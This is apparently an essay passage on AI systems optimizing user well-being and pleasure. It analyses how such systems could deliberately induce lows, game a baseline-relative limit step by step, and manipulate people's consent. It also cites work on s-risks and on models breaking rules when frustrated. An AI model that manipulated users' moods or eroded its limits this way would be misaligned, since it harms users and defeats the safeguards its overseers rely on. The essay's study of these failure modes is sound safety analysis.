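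Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to stop optimizing for immediate approval and call on companies to offer a mode of their language models that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on, and could ask the model to carry out requests, think through a problem with them or challenge them as a coach would. The model would have to explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it.

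The proposal allows for discomfort. Anderson and colleagues point out that an athlete may be in pain while setting a personal record, and that mentors earn trust partly by saying unwelcome things. They also cite adaptation as a reason not to maximize brief improvements in mood. A model that followed this advice would have less reason to flatter people, but it would need to distinguish discomfort that helps them reach a goal from discomfort that only makes a later session feel better.

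Their suggested measures could also go wrong. They would reward models for reducing regret and helping people progress towards their goals over weeks or longer. A model that caused someone's poor start could get credit for their later progress, like the companion with its weekly sessions. A person who had come to expect less might also report less regret. Anderson and colleagues' rules on choice, explanation and overruling would help catch such cases, as long as the person could see what the model was doing.

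### Safeguards and their gaps

The simplest safeguard is to measure pain separately, so that a high score for pleasure can't hide it. This would expose an app that ignored bad periods, but only if someone took measurements during them. A companion that recorded both joy and distress during its sessions would still miss the worry it caused between them. Measuring pain separately also doesn't settle how much pleasure should make up for a given amount of pain.

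Developers could limit how far the system may push anyone below their baseline, but the limit has to refer to a baseline that the system can't move. Suppose the rule is that nobody may be more than 2 units below their current baseline, which starts at 10, and α is 0.5. If the system lowers a person's circumstances to 8, their baseline falls to 9, so the system can lower their circumstances to 7 in the next period and to 6 in the one after. By the eighth period, the system has lowered the person's circumstances to 1 without breaking the rule, and the person has felt −2 in every period.

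Using the baseline the person would have had without the system prevents that slide. But a limit on depth still allows any number of shallow lows, so the developers would also need to limit the total time spent in lows. They would have to make both limits firm, because if the system only loses 20 units for breaking a limit, it still gains 10 from a low that adds 30.

If a system is scored against how people would have felt had it done nothing, it is no longer rewarded for first making them feel worse. In the companion example, that baseline would be a mood of −2 all week. Lasting help would score +4 all week, and the worrying message would score −2 for as long as it kept the person's mood at −4. The developers would have to estimate the baseline, perhaps by withholding the system from some people at random.

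Inaction can be hard to define. For a system that controls the heating, doing nothing might mean leaving the thermostat alone or never turning the heating on, and under the second definition a cold house would count as normal. People can also become dependent on a system. Suppose someone who once had a mood of −2 without the companion would now fall to −4 if it stopped. Keeping them at −1 would look like an improvement of 3, although they are only 1 point better off than if they had never used it. The comparison should therefore be with people who never started. Even that comparison wouldn't rule out a low that really increased the net total.

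Consent is the main protection against a system that is designed to maximize the right total of pleasure but has no limits on its methods. People should know that the system may make them feel worse, agree to that specifically, and be able to stop it at once. Someone who asks a chatbot to challenge them has agreed to hear criticism, but not to receive a worrying message before every session.

Consent also has limits when the system can influence what people agree to. Bob would object to conspiracy theories before seeing them and ask for more afterwards. A system could also lower someone's expectations until they accepted treatment they would once have refused. Asking for consent before the system has had much influence, and again after a break from it, would make this harder. People who know that a low is coming may also enjoy the recovery less, so a low that the system discloses might no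 longer increase total pleasure.

These gaps would matter most in a very powerful system. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses outcomes with far more severe suffering than has ever existed on Earth. It doesn't cover lows that a system causes for contrast or relief, but some of its concerns apply. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI with mostly correct values and one serious flaw could cause more suffering than an AI whose goals had nothing to do with human values. A system that valued pleasure but ignored pain would fit that description.

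Even without such a flaw, an AI that simply added up happiness and suffering might accept enormous suffering in exchange for greater happiness. Sotala and Gloor imagine one whose goal is to fill the universe with happy lives as quickly as possible. If robots that suffered were the fastest to build, it might use them instead of taking the time to design painless ones. The same reasoning would lead it to cause severe lows in billions of people if it calculated that their later pleasure would outweigh the suffering.

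Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails safety checks. For a system that manages people's moods, the fallback might be to restore their usual circumstances and stop intervening. The checks would have to recognize a harmful low, so they couldn't rely on the same faulty measure that had led the system to cause it. Sotala and Gloor also warn against a fallback goal of reducing suffering where several powerful AIs compete, because the others could threaten to create suffering to control the AI with that goal.

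### Whether AI systems could have lows

A maximizer might also have to count the feelings of AI systems, if they have any. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, study what they call functional welfare. They use the term for behaviour that resembles that of a being faring well or badly, and that varies with how well a model represents itself as doing relative to its goals. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, it showed more signs of frustration and became more likely to break rules. Further training reduced both effects. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines three earlier studies of this kind and argues that their results could reflect preferences, judgements or role-play instead of anything that works like pleasure or pain. None of the three tested whether models act to change their own internal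 states, as a person does by taking a painkiller. Even if a model has states that work like pleasure and pain, it might not consciously feel them. The evidence is far too weak to show that an AI system could enjoy relief, let alone that anyone should frustrate one to provide it.
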